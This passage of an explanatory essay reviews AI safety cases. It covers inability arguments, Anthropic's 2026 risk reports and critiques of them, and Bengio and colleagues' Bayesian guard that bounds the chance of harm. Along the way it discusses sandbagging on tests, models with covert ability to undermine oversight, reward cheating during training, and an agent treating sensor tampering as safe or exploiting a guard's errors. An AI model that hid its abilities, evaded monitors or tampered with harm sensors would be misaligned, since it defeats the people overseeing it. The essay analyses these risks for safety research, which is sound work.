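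**The model stays fixed.** Clymer and colleagues state as a premise that the system must remain incapable even as it learns or as people modify it during the period the case covers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't take it offline when the safety case fails. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in safety cases for models with published weights.

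Their template also leaves some completeness claims as unsupported assumptions. These include the claims that weak testing effort and sandbagging are the only key reasons a test might understate ability, and that the choice of tasks and thresholds covers everything relevant about the proxy tasks. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for these safety cases. This concern is justified, since a single overlooked reason could make a capable model look harmless.

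### After models gain the ability

An inability argument holds only for a limited time if models keep improving. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that those for later systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs.

Anthropic's February 2026 report still used an inability argument for one major risk, that AI could speed up research faster than society can manage. The company judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be "far from being able to fully automate" the necessary work. But it also noted that its tests were saturating, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show the limits of their ability.

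METR raised a different problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, so showing that a model can't fully automate research doesn't show that it is below the level at which harm begins. METR also doubted the evidence from staff surveys, because its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. By the time of the review, the reviewed report's claims no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos Preview.

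The margin has since narrowed. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company would keep Model 2 internal. Claude Mythos 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks had already forced a change of approach, so that safety depended at first on who could use the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, tests before the model's release found a meaningful leap in its offensive ability, and Anthropic initially held it back from general release.

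For sabotage, Anthropic's argument now relies on a narrower inability. The August report accepts that models sometimes misbehave, but its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The report then divides misalignment into kinds that people have already seen, unknown kinds that appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. For each, it estimates:

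risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of harm that nobody prevents

The factors are not independent, because a model that can hide its behaviour is both harder to detect and harder to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that without covert capabilities the chance of serious misalignment is 0.01 and a tenth of the harm goes unprevented. For one unit of harm, the risk is 0.001. With covert capabilities, let the chance be 0.1 and the unprevented fraction 0.9, for a risk of 0.09. If there is a 5% chance that the models have these capabilities:

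0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0055

This is more than five times the figure calculated by assuming the first claim is true. Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim failed, many of its other claims would fail too.

Much of the evidence for that claim is that nobody has caught a model doing anything worse, and this evidence is only as good as the company's ability to detect such behavior. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that the earliest of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents went undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

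Mowshowitz also objects that the company chose the eight pathways and then worked on defences against them, so success against those eight is little evidence of success against a ninth. They would be a fair sample of unexpected risks only if nobody had prepared for them. In April, Anthropic had made the more modest claim that its pathways, together with others that the same safeguards address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. This is still an assumption about completeness, like those in the 2024 template.

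The scope of the threat model has also changed. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August versions exclude honest mistakes. An agent that carelessly destroys safety data may therefore fall outside the newer argument, even though the loss is the same. Anthropic could reasonably cover mistakes in a separate safety case, but a reader who compares only the ratings wouldn't know that one was needed.

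### A critique from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that safety cases for advanced AI models start too late. In most of these cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aerospace system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step in that process.

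Relying only on tests is a serious weakness in an inability argument, because the argument has no other support if the tests failed to draw out the model's ability. Decisions during development, such as keeping material about biological weapons out of the training data, could provide separate support. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with such decisions and continue until the developer retires the model.

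They also criticise a step in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel kinds of attack directly with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan, but do not argue why these make the risk acceptable. The criticism is fair, since all three concern how the developer would respond, and an attack could do its damage first. Goemans and colleagues list this possibility as a defeater but leave the answer to a fuller safety case.

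Another complaint is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But a method designed as a replacement may still work as a supplement, especially if the developer's own staff write the safety case.

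Some AI researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues at York think his criticism describes safety cases written after the fact. They see a good safety case as a way to collect evidence about risks during development, when the developer can still change the design.

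Goemans and colleagues partly anticipated the main objection in 2024, when they wrote that a comprehensive safety case for a model's whole life did not seem feasible yet, and that decisions before deployment also needed assurance. Anthropic's 2026 assessments include evidence from development. For Mythos Preview, the company checked training tasks for rewards that the model could earn by cheating, and monitored its behaviour during training. It fixed numerous problems this way but missed others, and the model trained on some faulty tasks.

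The York proposal's usefulness depends on whether anyone knows which development decisions make a model safe. Propeller designers can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but AI developers have much less basis for predicting the effects of their decisions, so tests of the finished model will probably remain the main evidence for some time. The example safety case by Feakins and colleagues includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is a good guide to what evidence developers should look for, but nobody has yet completed it, and several of its results are still "X%".

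### A mathematical bound on harm

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what an agent might do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way for a guard to calculate, before each action, an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm. The guard blocks the action if the bound is too high.

They compare the method to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' predictions could be far too low if that member is in the minority. The highest prediction is safe to use because the correct member's prediction can't exceed it, but one eccentric member could then block everything. The method therefore uses only the predictions of members whose theories are reasonably plausible given the data.

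Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Suppose three theories start with equal weights, and the data then give these results for a proposed action (the figures are invented):

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
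| B | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.013. To find the cautious bound, the guard ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.03, it keeps B, because 0.08 is more than 0.03 × 0.98, and drops C, because 0.02 is less than 0.03 × 1. The cautious bound is the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories, which is 0.03. If the operator allows at most 0.02, the guard blocks the action under the cautious bound, though it would have allowed it under the average.

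Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound, however much data arrives, provided that:

α < δ × P(true theory)

P(true theory) is the weight given to the true theory before seeing any data. In the example it is one third, so δ = 0.1 limits α to 0.033, and α = 0.03 is small enough. The bound therefore holds with at least 90% probability. The data don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging source, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

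With 1,000 equally weighted theories, the same 90% guarantee would need α below 0.0001. The guard would then have to keep many more far-fetched theories and would block more harmless actions. If the true theory isn't on the list, its weight is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

The team tested the method on a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent knew that one of 1,024 rules determined the average rewards but didn't know which. Over 10,000 games, the guard rejected almost everything when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was large, the guard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The true rule was always one of the 1,024, so the experiment satisfied the theorem's main condition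 by design and couldn't show what happens when that condition fails.

The risk of harm from each action can be low while the risk over a whole task is high. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each of 25 actions has a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a one in a million chance of harm, has about a 1% chance of causing harm.

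The main objection is that nobody can check whether the true theory is on the list. If every listed theory predicts the data badly, that suggests the true one is missing. But good predictions don't prove that it is present, because a false theory can match the true one on everything seen so far and still be wrong about an action nobody has tried.

Bengio and colleagues describe such a pair themselves. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when a sensor records harm. Their predictions are identical as long as the sensor works, so data collected under those conditions cannot distinguish them. The guard can block tampering with the sensor if both theories are on the list and the first counts tampering as harm. If only the second is on the list, the guard could treat switching off the sensor as safe.

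A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it usually leaves less weight for each theory and so makes the guard more restrictive. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights settle on the listed theories closest to it. "Closest" here means best at predicting observations, and a theory could predict ordinary days very well but be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues suggest that theories covering only part of the world might remove the need for one complete true theory, but they leave this as an open problem.

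The calculation is also too large to do exactly for a realistic agent, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The guard could still be useful as an extra check, because even a list without the true theory may include one cautious enough for the guard to block a dangerous action. But a safety case that claims the mathematical guarantee would have to state as an assumption that the list contains the true theory.
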